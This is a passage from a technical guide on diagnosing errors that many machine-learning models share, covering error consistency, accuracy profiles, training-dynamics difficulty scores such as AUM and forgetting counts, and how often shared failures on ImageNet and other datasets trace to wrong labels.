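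The researchers then tested 11 much more varied models, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a heavily compressed network and CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. They counted an image as trivial if at most one model misclassified it, and as impossible if at most one model classified it correctly. By this rule, 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for the first pool because the rule is looser, but the pattern clearly does not depend on ResNet-18.

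When the team removed the trivial and impossible images, error consistency fell, in many cases to near zero. Some of that fall is automatic, since nearly all the models agreed on the removed images. The rest still suggests that the images, and not just the similarity of the models, account for much of the overlap in errors.

People can often tell images that every network classifies correctly from images that every network misses. Nine observers looked at 149 pairs, with one image of each kind, and picked the one they thought was harder for a network. They were right 81% of the time on average, with individual scores between 72% and 89%. In a second experiment, eight observers described 300 images. The networks' mean accuracy was 64% on images described as having a clear main category and 37% on those without one. It was 61% on objects shown in a normal way and 34% on objects shown very oddly.

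These descriptions point to different causes. An image without a main category may have several defensible labels, while an odd viewpoint may just be rare in the training data. Calling an image "impossible" means only that every model in one pool misclassified it, whatever the cause.

The calculation with 0.31¹³ assumes that all models have the same accuracy, which is rarely true of real pools. A permutation test avoids this assumption by keeping each model's number of errors fixed while shuffling them across the samples. It counts the samples that every model misses after each shuffle, and repeats this many times. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to five networks that classify magnified photographs of skin lesions, using five-fold cross-validation. The networks shared 823 failures, while nearly all of the 100,000 shuffles produced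 between 0 and 3.

The test shows that the errors coincide far more often than they would by chance, but not why. Cino and colleagues point out that similar architectures and shared training data could produce the same result. They therefore asked six dermatologists to diagnose 190 of the difficult images and 80 images that every network had classified correctly. The doctors' diagnoses matched the recorded label 29.6% of the time on the difficult images and 66.2% on the others.

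A fault specific to the networks is therefore unlikely to explain most of the list. Many of the labels also came from biopsies, which makes wrong labels a less likely explanation. Missing information becomes more likely, because a biopsy can settle a diagnosis that a photograph leaves uncertain. But doctors and networks may both miss something in the image that another method could use.

### Why one run and one size are not enough

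A single training run can give a reliable accuracy and still be poor evidence about any particular sample. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained five sizes of the language model BERT, 50 times each per task. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, two runs of the same size that differed only in the seed for the final stage of training gave different predictions on about 8% of the samples. Their accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

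An unbroken series of failures is weak evidence if the series is short. A model with a 45% chance of getting a sample right will still miss it in all five of five runs about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Even 20 misses in 20 runs are consistent, at the same 5% level, with a chance of about 14%. In the running example, five repeats are therefore weak evidence about any one configuration. The 120 predictions together are much stronger evidence, but weaker than 120 independent trials would be.

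Larger models also make some errors that smaller ones don't. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100, with sizes from 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters and five seeds per size. In the simpler of two families, accuracy rose from 41.7% for the smallest network to 75.3% for the largest, which had 4.7 million parameters. They measured the overlap between these two networks' errors as the number of images both missed divided by the number at least one missed. The overlap would be 0.42 if the smaller network missed every image the larger one did, and 0.21 if their errors were independent. It was 0.35, which implies that both networks missed about 2,150 of the 10,000 test images and that the larger one missed roughly 300 that the smaller one classified correctly.

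Chance differences between runs must account for some of those 300 images. Zhong and colleagues had corrected for such differences by forming two groups, each half small models and half large ones, and measuring how much the groups differed by chance. After this correction, the largest BERT was still worse than the smallest on at least 1–4% of samples across three tasks, although its overall accuracy was 2–10 points higher. Some of these samples had wrong or debatable labels, but others were correctly labelled.

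The pool of models should include intermediate sizes as well as the smallest and largest. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and identifies 171 combinations of model family and subtask in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one. In 87% of these, accuracy went up and down with size instead of falling steadily, so comparing only the smallest and largest models could miss the size that works best.

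If accuracy stops rising as models in one family get larger, that does not establish a limit either. In the second family that Alnemari and colleagues tested, going from 9.0 to 19.8 million parameters raised accuracy only from 70.0% to 70.2%. The simpler network, with 4.7 million parameters, scored five points higher.

### Accuracy profiles

Counting how many models misclassify a sample groups weak and strong models together. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) proposes separating them with an accuracy profile, a curve A(p) that gives the probability that a model with overall test accuracy p classifies a given sample correctly. The researchers drew the curve by training networks repeatedly and varying the training time, though in principle they could have varied model size or the amount of data instead.

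They sorted the curves into four types. The percentages in this table are invented to show the shapes:

| Type | Right at p = 50% | Right at p = 70% | Right at p = 90% | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 96% | 99% | 100% | Even weak models succeed |
| Compatible | 51% | 69% | 91% | Success follows overall accuracy |
| Hard | 1% | 2% | 4% | Even strong models fail |
| Non-monotone | 70% | 45% | 20% | Better models fail more often over part of the range |

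The sorting rule first adds up every drop in the curve as p increases. If the drops total more than 0.1, the sample is non-monotone. Otherwise, it is matched to the nearest of three template curves: A(p) = 1 for easy samples, A(p) = p for compatible ones and A(p) = 0 for hard ones.

If a pool contains only strong models, the last two types can look the same. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph labeled "Dalmatian" also contains a football. Weaker networks predict "Dalmatian", while more accurate ones give some probability to the ball and predict "Dalmatian" less often. The label is ambiguous in that case, but Kaplun and colleagues also found non-monotone samples with clear labels.

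"Deconstructing Distributions: A Pointwise Framework of Learning" introduced a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. Its images come from the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and a version of CLIP classified all of them correctly, a filter meant to exclude wrong and ambiguous labels. The set contains the 100 most non-monotone images in each class, meaning those on which accuracy fell most as models improved overall. As networks trained from scratch improved from 60% to 80% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, their accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 points. Pretraining on ImageNet removed most of this effect. Weaker or pretrained models may therefore correctly classify an image that strong networks trained from scratch consistently get wrong.

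But one success by a weak model does not prove that a sample is predictable. If the label is wrong, a weak model may match it by making the same mistake. Better models will then stop predicting that label, so the resulting profile also falls.

### Ten architectures that miss the same pixels

Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually careful version of this check in *Ten Architectures, One Error*. They used Salinas, an aerial image of farmland with 204 wavelength bands per pixel. The task is to assign each pixel to one of 16 kinds of land cover, and 54,129 pixels have labels.

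Researchers often split such an image randomly into training and test pixels. In a random split of this image, 47.69% of the test pixels were directly next to a training pixel, usually in the same field and with nearly the same spectrum. Faghih and colleagues instead divided the labelled pixels into contiguous blocks and left unused pixels between the training and test blocks. Models that use a patch of surrounding pixels need more separation, because two patches that extend r pixels in every direction can overlap unless their centres are at least 2r + 1 pixels apart. The team therefore limited patches to 5 by 5 pixels and kept only test pixels whose patches contained no labelled pixel from outside the test blocks, which left 39,191 test pixels.

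The ten architectures ranged from a linear method, a support vector machine and a random forest to convolutional networks, a transformer and a state-space model. Each had 90 tuning trials and five runs with different seeds. The average macro F1 score (F1 averaged over the 16 classes) was 0.779, compared with 0.926 under a random split with equally little training data.

With the first seed, all ten models classified 16,394 pixels correctly and all ten missed 1,779, or 4.5% of the test pixels. Fewer pixels were missed by exactly six models than by nine or ten, so the shared failures form a distinct group. All ten models missed 1,156 of these 1,779 pixels with all five seeds. This is strong evidence that the failures persist, although two of the methods give the same result whatever the seed, so the 50 runs amount to at most 42 different models.

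Most of these failures are the same mistake. The ten models made 17,790 wrong predictions on the 1,779 pixels, and 14,842 of them, or 83%, assigned class 15 to pixels labelled as class 8. Only 424 assigned class 8 to pixels labelled as class 15. In the dataset's class list, class 8 is "grapes, untrained" and class 15 is "vineyard, untrained", so the two may be hard to distinguish even by definition.

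The researchers attribute the shared failures to spectral ambiguity, meaning that the two classes reflect light too similarly to separate. The one-way confusion is consistent with this explanation, because where the spectra overlap and class 15 is more common, the best classifier always predicts class 15 and misclassifies every class-8 pixel.

But scarce data could produce the same pattern. The 4,465 training pixels came from a limited number of blocks, and the failing test pixels may belong to parts of the vineyards that those blocks do not represent. Under the random split, the best model scored 0.988, so it is unlikely to have confused two of the 16 classes on many pixels. Many of the failing pixels were therefore probably predictable when there were training pixels nearby. The models may have learned real differences within the crop, or they may just have matched each pixel to its neighbours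 in the same field. Separate images of the same crops would help to distinguish these explanations, but this study used one image and divided it only one way.

The strict split also forced the two best models to use smaller patches than in their published versions, and it ruled out a large pretrained model for this kind of image because that model needs a much wider patch. The information needed to classify the sample might lie in its surroundings or come from pretraining on other scenes.

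### When a persistent error is still predictable

The most common weakness of the check is a pool of models that resemble one another, which can happen even when their architectures differ. Kaplun and colleagues found that the profiles of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch were much closer to those of a different architecture trained from scratch than to those of a pretrained ResNet-18. Adding a model with different pretraining data may therefore diversify the pool more than adding another architecture with the same training. A model that uses a different kind of reasoning, or a human expert restricted to the same inputs, adds even more diversity. For example, radiologists given the same images avoided some of the errors shared by the eight chest X-ray algorithms in the previous section.

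Leakage between training and test data usually hides persistent errors. If the training data contains a near-copy of a sample with the same label, a model can get the sample right by memorising the copy, even when that label is wrong. If the copies have conflicting labels, training on one can make the model fail on the other. Such copies are common. Faghih and colleagues cite a count in which 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images duplicated a training image, and Cino and colleagues noticed several photographs of the same lesion in their data. Language models still get some of their own training examples wrong, but a correct answer is much less informative when the model has already seen the sample or a near-copy. The remedy is to keep all the records from one patient, field or document in the same fold.

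Even a varied pool with clean data can be overtaken by later models. On the same 50,000 ImageNet images for which 13 networks left about 7,150 shared failures, the 66 classifiers in *Hard or Mislabeled?* left 1,892. The study then tried 36 other models, which had learned from images paired with text or from much larger collections of images:

| Images that the 66 classifiers missed | Number | Mean accuracy of the 36 other models | Best of the 36 |
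| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 40 of 66 wrong | 7,303 | 28% | 41% |
| At least 50 of 66 wrong | 5,735 | 22% | 35% |
| All 66 wrong | 1,892 | 7% | 13% |
| All 66 wrong, label confirmed, one kind of object | 41 | 25% | 49% |

Most images in the third row have wrong labels, which partly explains the low accuracy there. To avoid this problem, the last row includes only images for which two separate relabellings confirmed the original label and no other. One of the new models classified about 20 of these 41 images correctly, although all 66 earlier classifiers had failed on them.

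The number of persistent errors also depends on which classes the models can choose from. The study reapplied the selection rule behind ImageNet-A, a benchmark of photographs that ResNet-50 networks had misclassified. When the network could choose only among the benchmark's 200 classes, 2.3% of the images met the rule for failure, compared with 6.9% when it could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The best of the study's 103 models now correctly classifies 91.5% of a sample from ImageNet-A.

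## Scoring samples by how they behave during training

The check in the previous section takes 1,200 training runs for 1,000 samples, and it lists failures without identifying their causes. Several other scores need only one run, or a few. Most record how a model's answer for each sample changes over the epochs, which are repeated passes through the training data. Researchers use these scores to find wrong labels, rank samples by difficulty and choose data that a model doesn't need.

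These scores usually describe training samples, whereas a persistent error is a failure on held-out data. A large network eventually fits almost any training label, even a random one, so the scores depend on how soon and how steadily it fits each label.

The cross-validation runs already provide most of the data needed for these scores. Each sample is in the training data for nine of the ten models in a round, so five rounds give it 45 training histories per configuration. The only extra work is to save the predictions after every epoch, for models that train in epochs.

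### What each score measures

In the table, p_e(k) is the probability that the model gives to class k after epoch e, y is the recorded label and E is the number of epochs. The logit z_e(k) is the model's raw output for class k, before it becomes a probability.

| Score | Formula | A high value means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting events | Number of times the model goes from right to wrong on the sample | The model repeatedly learns the sample and loses it again |
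| Mean confidence | μ = (1/E) × Σ p_e(y) | The model soon agrees with the label |
| Variability | σ = √((1/E) × Σ (p_e(y) − μ)²) | The probability changes a lot during training |
| Area under the margin (AUM) | (1/E) × Σ (z_e(y) − largest other z_e(k)) | The model clearly prefers the recorded label (a negative value means it mostly prefers another) |
| Error-vector norm (EL2N) | √(Σ (p_e(k) − t(k))²) over all classes k, where t(k) is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others | The prediction is far from the label at epoch e |
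| Variance of gradients (VoG) | Average over pixels of the spread of each pixel's gradient across epochs | The pixels that influence the output keep changing |
| Prediction depth | First layer from which every later layer agrees with the final prediction | The network settles on its answer only in its last layers |

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, introduced the forgetting count, the number of times a sample goes from correctly classified to misclassified during training. Checking every sample after every update would be too slow, so they check a sample only when it comes up in a training batch, which makes the count a lower bound. A sample that the model never gets right has no forgetting events, so they rank it as if the model had forgotten it infinitely often. In five runs on CIFAR-10, the network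 learned 31.3% of the training images and never forgot them in any run. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, the share was 91.7%.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced mean confidence and variability in *Dataset Cartography*, and plotted one against the other to make a "data map". They call samples with high confidence and low variability "easy to learn", those with low values of both "hard to learn", and those with high variability "ambiguous".

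The name "ambiguous" is misleading for our purposes because high variability defines that region, and a true coin-flip sample has zero variability if the model gives it a probability of 0.5 after every epoch. The researchers also compared their map with the judgements of five annotators per sample on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one follows from the other. Annotators agreed more on samples with high mean confidence, and variability added little information about their agreement beyond what confidence gave. Mean confidence is therefore a better indicator of human disagreement than variability.

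*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced AUM. The idea is that a picture of a bird labelled "dog" pulls the network towards "dog", while the correctly labelled birds pull it towards "bird", so the margin for "dog" stays negative for much of training. But zero is a poor cut-off for finding wrong labels, because when the researchers replaced 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels with random ones, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had a negative AUM.

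To find a better cut-off, they plant errors of their own:

1. Add a class that does not exist, and move a random 1/(c + 1) of the training samples into it, where c is the number of real classes.
2. Train until just before the first drop in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), so that the network has less time to memorise, and compute every sample's AUM.
3. Take the 99th percentile of AUM among the planted errors, and flag every other sample at or below it.
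4. Repeat with a different set of planted errors, to cover the samples used in the first run.

The invented class takes about 1% of the data when there are 100 classes, but with two classes it takes a third, or 333 of the 1,000 samples in the running example. That leaves the network much less to learn from.

EL2N is even quicker to compute, because it needs predictions from only one early epoch, usually averaged over a few runs. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite designed it in 2021 for discarding data early in training. The score ranges from 0 to √2, and with two classes it equals √2 × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label.

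VoG (variance of gradients) starts from the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a small change in that pixel would change the output. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) gives the formula for one pixel as √((1/K) × Σ (g_k − ḡ)²), where g_k is the gradient at the k-th of K saved stages of training and ḡ is their mean. This is a standard deviation, despite the name. The VoG score is its average over all the pixels.

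*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduces prediction depth, which is computed from the layers of one trained network rather than from its training history. At each layer, a simple classifier finds the training samples whose internal activity is most similar to that of the sample being scored, and takes a vote among their labels. The sample's depth is the first layer from which the result of every vote matches the network's final prediction. That prediction may be wrong, so a sample can have a low depth because the votes favour the wrong class from an early layer onward.

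### Four samples over ten epochs

The following two-class example uses invented probabilities. A sample counts as correctly classified in any epoch where the model gives its recorded label a probability p above 0.5, and the margin is ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Sample | Probability of the recorded label, epochs 1 to 10 | Mean confidence | Variability | Forgetting events | AUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
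| Easy | 0.70, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0 | 3.30 |
| Ambiguous | 0.55, 0.70, 0.35, 0.75, 0.30, 0.65, 0.40, 0.75, 0.35, 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Mislabelled | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 (never learned) | −2.11 |
| Rare but correct | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 (never learned) | −2.11 |

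None of the four scores distinguishes the mislabelled sample from the rare one. Their rows contain the same ten numbers in a different order, and averages and standard deviations do not depend on order. The rare sample's probability doubled in the last epoch, which might mean that the network is starting to learn it. But the probability also rises when a network starts to memorise a wrong label, so training for longer would not tell the two samples apart.

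The forgetting count alone cannot separate the easy sample from these two either, which is why never-learned samples need their special rule.

A less obvious confusion is between the ambiguous sample and a correctly labelled but unusual one. Suppose the unusual sample has the same ten probabilities, but in rising order from 0.30 to 0.75. The two samples then have the same mean confidence, variability and AUM, so they occupy the same point on the data map, even though the network learned the unusual sample steadily and kept changing its answer on the ambiguous one. The forgetting count does separate them, as it is 0 for the unusual sample and 4 for the ambiguous one.

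EL2N depends heavily on the chosen epoch. The ambiguous sample scores 0.35 at epoch 4 and 0.99 at epoch 5. The mislabelled and rare samples both score 1.34 at epoch 5.

With more than two classes, a model that gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1 may give 0.85 to a single other class or spread the rest over many. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts samples by both the probability of the recorded label and the highest probability of any class. It counts a sample as hard when another class gets a high probability, and as moderate when no class does. AUM also reflects this difference, while mean confidence does not. We expect a wrong label to lead to a confident prediction of another class, but a correctly labelled dog of an uncommon breed that looks like a fox can do so too.

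### Tests with planted and natural label errors

The simplest way to test a score is to change some labels at random and check whether the score separates those samples from the rest. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the most forgotten images were ones with changed labels, and every image with a changed label was forgotten at least once. The same images had far fewer forgetting events under their original labels, so the changed labels caused the extra forgetting.

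Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense, and retrained a language model on the altered data. A simple classifier that used only mean confidence then separated flipped from unflipped samples perfectly on a balanced test set, while one that used only variability had an F1 score of 70%. This was an easy test, because the researchers flipped only samples that had been easy for the model to learn, and a wrong label stands out far more on those than on difficult samples.

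They then applied the classifier to the original SNLI labels, and it flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 samples. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged samples without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged samples and 4% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled or ambiguous, so the flagged samples are clearly worth reviewing. If those rates hold throughout the dataset, about 11,400 of the flagged samples are doubtful, as are about 19,400 of the roughly 485,000 unflagged ones. The second estimate is based on roughly two samples out of 50 and could be far off, but it is a reason not to assume that unflagged samples are clean. The 76% also combines wrong labels with ambiguous samples, which need different remedies.

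Real annotators are more likely to confuse similar classes than to pick labels at random. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, compared the two kinds of error on medical images. They planted some errors uniformly at random and others according to the classes that a trained network tended to confuse. AUM achieved these F1 scores at finding them:

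| Images | 10% wrong, random | 10% wrong, confusable | 50% wrong, random | 50% wrong, confusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Prostate tissue | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Flagging every image | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The high scores on the right are less impressive than they look, because flagging every image scores 0.67 when half the labels are wrong (last row, calculated from the definition of F1). AUM scored lower than that on confusable errors in the eye images. When 10% of the labels are wrong, AUM does far better than flagging everything, but its list still contains many false alarms. Among 1,000 samples with 100 wrong labels, an F1 of 0.43 could mean flagging about 180 samples, of which 60 are mislabeled.

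Li and colleagues also show why uncertainty alone is a poor way to identify wrong labels. They plot the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, for two photographs of harmless moles, one labelled correctly and the other labelled "melanoma". The two curves are nearly the same throughout training. They therefore count entropy as positive in epochs where the prediction matches the label and negative where it does not, and sum these values over training. With 10% confusable errors in the skin images, this raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.48, slightly above AUM's 0.43.

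The new score also did best on natural errors. On chest X-rays labelled from written reports, with the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference, it reached an F1 of 0.84, and AUM came second at 0.80. The sign helps when the model's prediction comes to match a hard but correct label during training. It would not help with the mislabelled and rare samples in the example above, where the prediction differs from the label in all ten epochs and the sums are identical. Li and colleagues exclude samples with several defensible labels from their method's scope.

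### A benchmark with eight kinds of difficulty

Most of these scores had been tested almost entirely on finding wrong labels, which is only part of the problem. Seedat and colleagues compared 13 scores on eight kinds of difficulty, in more than 14,000 combinations of score, difficulty, dataset, model and random seed. They mainly used MNIST and CIFAR-10, where fewer than 0.5% of the labels are wrong, so that nearly every difficult sample would be one they had made.

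Some of the wrong labels were random, and others imitated likely human mistakes, such as a 1 labelled as a 7 or a car labelled as a truck. The researchers also blurred images or added noise, inserted images from an unrelated dataset, and created atypical views by shifting an image partly out of the frame or enlarging it. They varied the altered share from 10% to 50%, or from 5% to 25% for unrelated and atypical images. They judged each score by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every altered sample ranks ahead of every ordinary one.

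Random wrong labels and unrelated images were much easier to find than atypical views and mistakes a person would be likely to make. Scores that track the model's confidence during training, including data maps and AUM, performed best overall. Scores of the same type did not differ significantly, so choosing between data maps and AUM matters less than choosing a score of this type. A score that measures a sample's distance from the centre of its class was good at finding the likely human mistakes. Scores that use gradients were competitive when a small share of samples was altered but fell behind as that share grew.

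Seedat and colleagues advise using any of these scores only when the share of difficult samples is low, because the scores performed worse as that share approached half. Pleiss and colleagues had found the opposite for AUM on wrong labels, with precision and recall lowest when few labels were wrong. The two studies used different measures and training procedures, and a performance figure from either is a poor guide to performance on a dataset with a different error rate.

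The benchmark has a more basic limit for diagnosing individual failures. In nearly all the experiments, the researchers planted one kind of difficulty and tested whether a score could find it among ordinary samples, not whether the score could tell a wrong label from an atypical view. A score that detects both well will give them similar values, so it does little to show which one caused a failure. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cannot identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

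### Agreement between runs, scores and architectures

A ranking is of little use if another run would change it. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained a small network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed most of these scores in every run. They then compared averages over five runs with averages over five other runs. The median change in a sample's rank was 3–10% of the dataset, depending on the score, which would be 30 to 100 places out of 1,000 in the running example. The 95% intervals reached 10–40%. When they split the dataset into an easier and a harder half, 5–20% of the samples moved from one half to the other.

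Toneva and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.976 between forgetting counts from two groups of five runs, which seems to contradict this. Both results can hold because a correlation over a whole dataset mostly reflects the large gap between easy and hard samples, so it can be very high even when individual samples' scores change a lot. Kwok and colleagues found that the scores of hard samples generally varied more from run to run than those of easy ones.

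Different scores also measure much the same thing. A single component, to which all the scores contributed about equally, explained about 85% of the variation between samples. Forgetting events, VoG and two scores from earlier work accounted for about another 10%. Combining the scores into that one component did not make the ranking more stable, because the rest of the variation was independent from score to score. This is strong evidence that computing six scores will not sort failures into five causes.

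Even so, switching scores can change which samples are selected. *Identifying Key Challenges of Hardness-Based Resampling* (Pukowski and Osmani, 2025) used three of the scores to choose samples to remove from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Switching from AUM to EL2N or the forgetting count changed between 10% and 60% of the chosen samples, depending on the number removed. AUM needed the fewest runs to give stable results. EL2N was unreliable at ranking hard samples, and the forgetting count was unreliable at ranking easy ones, probably because so many of them tie at zero.

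Difficulty scores also depend on the model's architecture. Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depth was highly consistent across seeds and similar architectures, but convolutional networks agreed less well with a plain fully connected one. Kwok and colleagues looked for the individual images whose difficulty depended most on the architecture. For most of the scores, the values for eight such images were enough to tell two kinds of convolutional network apart without error. These images were visibly harder than those whose difficulty stayed the same. A high difficulty score therefore partly reflects the model, especially for the hard samples that matter most here.

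An extreme case comes from Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*. They trained some networks to detect tumours in infrared images of prostate tissue, and others to do so in ordinary images of the same tissue after staining. The infrared networks classified 76.4% of test images correctly, and the stained-image networks 83.9%. When another network converted the infrared images into imitation stained ones, accuracy rose to 83.2%, so the infrared images already contained the necessary information. The researchers did not compute training scores, but scores from the infrared networks would presumably have overstated how hard many of these images were.

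### Choosing a score

| Score | When to use it | What it cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting events | To find samples that a network learns once and keeps, many of which the training set can spare | Whether an often forgotten sample is mislabelled, unusual or ambiguous |
| Mean confidence and variability | For a first overview of a whole dataset from one run | Whether low confidence comes from a wrong label or a rare case, or whether high variability means that people would disagree |
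| AUM | To rank suspected wrong labels, particularly when only a few runs are affordable | That a sample below the cut-off is mislabelled |
| EL2N | For a quick early pass when full training is expensive | A reliable order among the hardest samples |
| VoG | As a partly independent second opinion on images, averaged over several runs | Whether the label or the image is the source of the trouble |
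| Prediction depth | For a network that somebody has already trained, with no record of the epochs | Whether the answer on which the network settles is correct |

Five runs are a sensible minimum for decisions about individual samples, though the results of Kwok and colleagues suggest that five are often too few. The 45 histories per configuration from the cross-validation are a better basis, but their training data overlap, so they provide less information than 45 independent runs would.

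Deleting the samples with the worst scores sometimes helps. When Pleiss and colleagues removed 13% of CIFAR-100, the test error fell by 1.2 percentage points. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model only on the third of WinoGrande with the lowest confidence, it scored 87.2% on a separately collected test set, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything. Many of the hard samples were evidently correctly labelled and useful. Choosing which samples to delete therefore requires checking their labels, and no score in the table can replace that check.

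The scores are less informative about persistent errors than about a dataset as a whole. They mostly measure the same thing, and persistent errors are already near the hard end of the ranking, so the scores add little beyond an order among the hardest samples, where the noise is greatest. In the running example, a person can inspect all 70 persistent errors. With several thousand, as on ImageNet, sorting by average AUM takes little compute and helps decide which labels to check first. The memorisation score, which compares models trained with and without a sample, takes much more compute but measures something that none of these training histories contain.

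## Finding wrong labels among the persistent failures

When a label is wrong, a good model usually fails on the sample because it gives the correct answer, which scoring counts as an error. If a photograph of a fox is labelled "dog" and those are the only two classes, a model that recognises such foxes 95% of the time fails on this sample 95% of the time, and a model that recognises them 99% of the time fails 99% of the time. With more classes, failure is even more likely, because a model that mistakes the fox for something else matches the label only if it answers "dog".

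Checking persistent errors for wrong labels tends to find isolated mistakes but miss habitual ones. If annotators regularly label foxes as dogs, the training data contains the same mistake, and a model that learns it will also classify new foxes as dogs. Its predictions will match the wrong labels, so they won't be counted as errors.

### How often a shared failure has a wrong label

The best measurement comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?*, which uses the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet because people have relabelled all of them twice. In the study, a failure screen is a rule that keeps only the images a set of models gets wrong, and survivors are the images it keeps. The study checks labels mainly against ReImageNet, the newer relabelling. A recorded label counts as wrong if ReImageNet's annotators marked neither its class nor a duplicate of that class in the image. By this test, 11.1%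 of the labels are wrong, excluding images on which the annotators were unsure.

Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers missed, ReImageNet has a definite answer for 1,833, and 61% of those have a wrong label. Another 26% are correctly labelled but show several objects from ImageNet's classes. Only 11%, or 204 images, show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the models could name. For 71% of the images that every model missed, at least one model named something that people also found in the picture.

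A short identity connects these figures. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the screen, and f the share of all images that survive. Then πc is the share of all images that are both wrongly labelled and survivors, and dividing by f gives θ, the share of wrong labels among the survivors:

θ = πc/f

Here f is 1,833 out of 48,912 images with a definite answer, or 3.75%. Solving for c gives 0.61 × 0.0375 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21, so about a fifth of wrongly labelled images survive. For correctly labelled images the same calculation gives 0.39 × 0.0375 / 0.889 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%. A wrongly labelled image is about 13 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

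The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation for milder screens:

| Screen | Share of images that survive | Wrong labels among survivors | Wrongly labelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% | about 59% | about 19% |
| At least 40 of 66 fail | 14.6% | 38% | about 50% | about 10% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11.5% | 42% | about 44% | about 7% |
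| All 66 fail | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% | about 1.6% |

As the screen gets stricter, it removes correctly labelled images faster than wrongly labelled ones, an effect the study calls error enrichment. Each time the number of remaining images halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4.

The table also shows that about four fifths of the wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set are not on the all-66 list, because at least one model gave the recorded answer. Checking the list is enough for explaining the persistent errors, but cleaning a whole dataset requires a looser rule that also flags images only some models miss.

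Requiring every model to fail has no particular advantage for finding label errors, either. The study also ranked images by the average probability that the 66 models gave to the recorded label, and took the same number from the bottom. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were also among the images that every model misclassified.

As models improve, wrong labels should account for a larger share of their errors. Among the images that a single model misclassifies, the share with wrong labels rose from 18% for AlexNet, a network from 2012, to 42% for the most accurate of the 66 models. Much of this increase is the same effect as in the table, since a more accurate model misclassifies fewer images.

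### Other datasets, and an exception

ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 images that researchers collected by imitating ImageNet's original procedure. All 66 classifiers missed 726 of them, and a separate human relabelling found wrong labels on 67% of those 726, compared with 11.9% of the whole set. A curve fitted to the original images had predicted 46%. Its predictions for two other families of models on the original images were within 2.4 percentage points on average, so it seems to transfer better to new models than to new images.

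About 50 people voted on each CIFAR-10 test image, and the most common vote differs from the recorded label for only 0.8% of images, or about 80. Yet about half the labels were wrong in the lists left by the strictest screens. One screen left 13 images, 7 of them mislabelled, so it kept only about 9% of the wrong labels but just 6 of the roughly 9,920 correctly labelled images. If the models are good enough, even a dataset with very clean labels can produce a list of failures in which half are label errors.

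Questionable labels are also more common among persistent failures in tasks where a question can have more than one right answer. VQA v2 is a benchmark of questions about images, each answered by ten people. In 19% of the questions, fewer than half the annotators gave the official answer. Among the questions that all six tested models failed, the share was 66%. Some of those official answers are mistakes and others are one reasonable answer among several, so selecting the questions that every model fails finds both kinds.

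The exception is the selection rule behind ImageNet-A, which limits the model to 200 classes. The curve predicted that 60% of the samples it kept would have wrong labels, but *Hard or Mislabeled?* measured 24%. When the model could choose from all 1,000 classes, 28% had wrong labels, close to the curve's prediction for that version of the rule.

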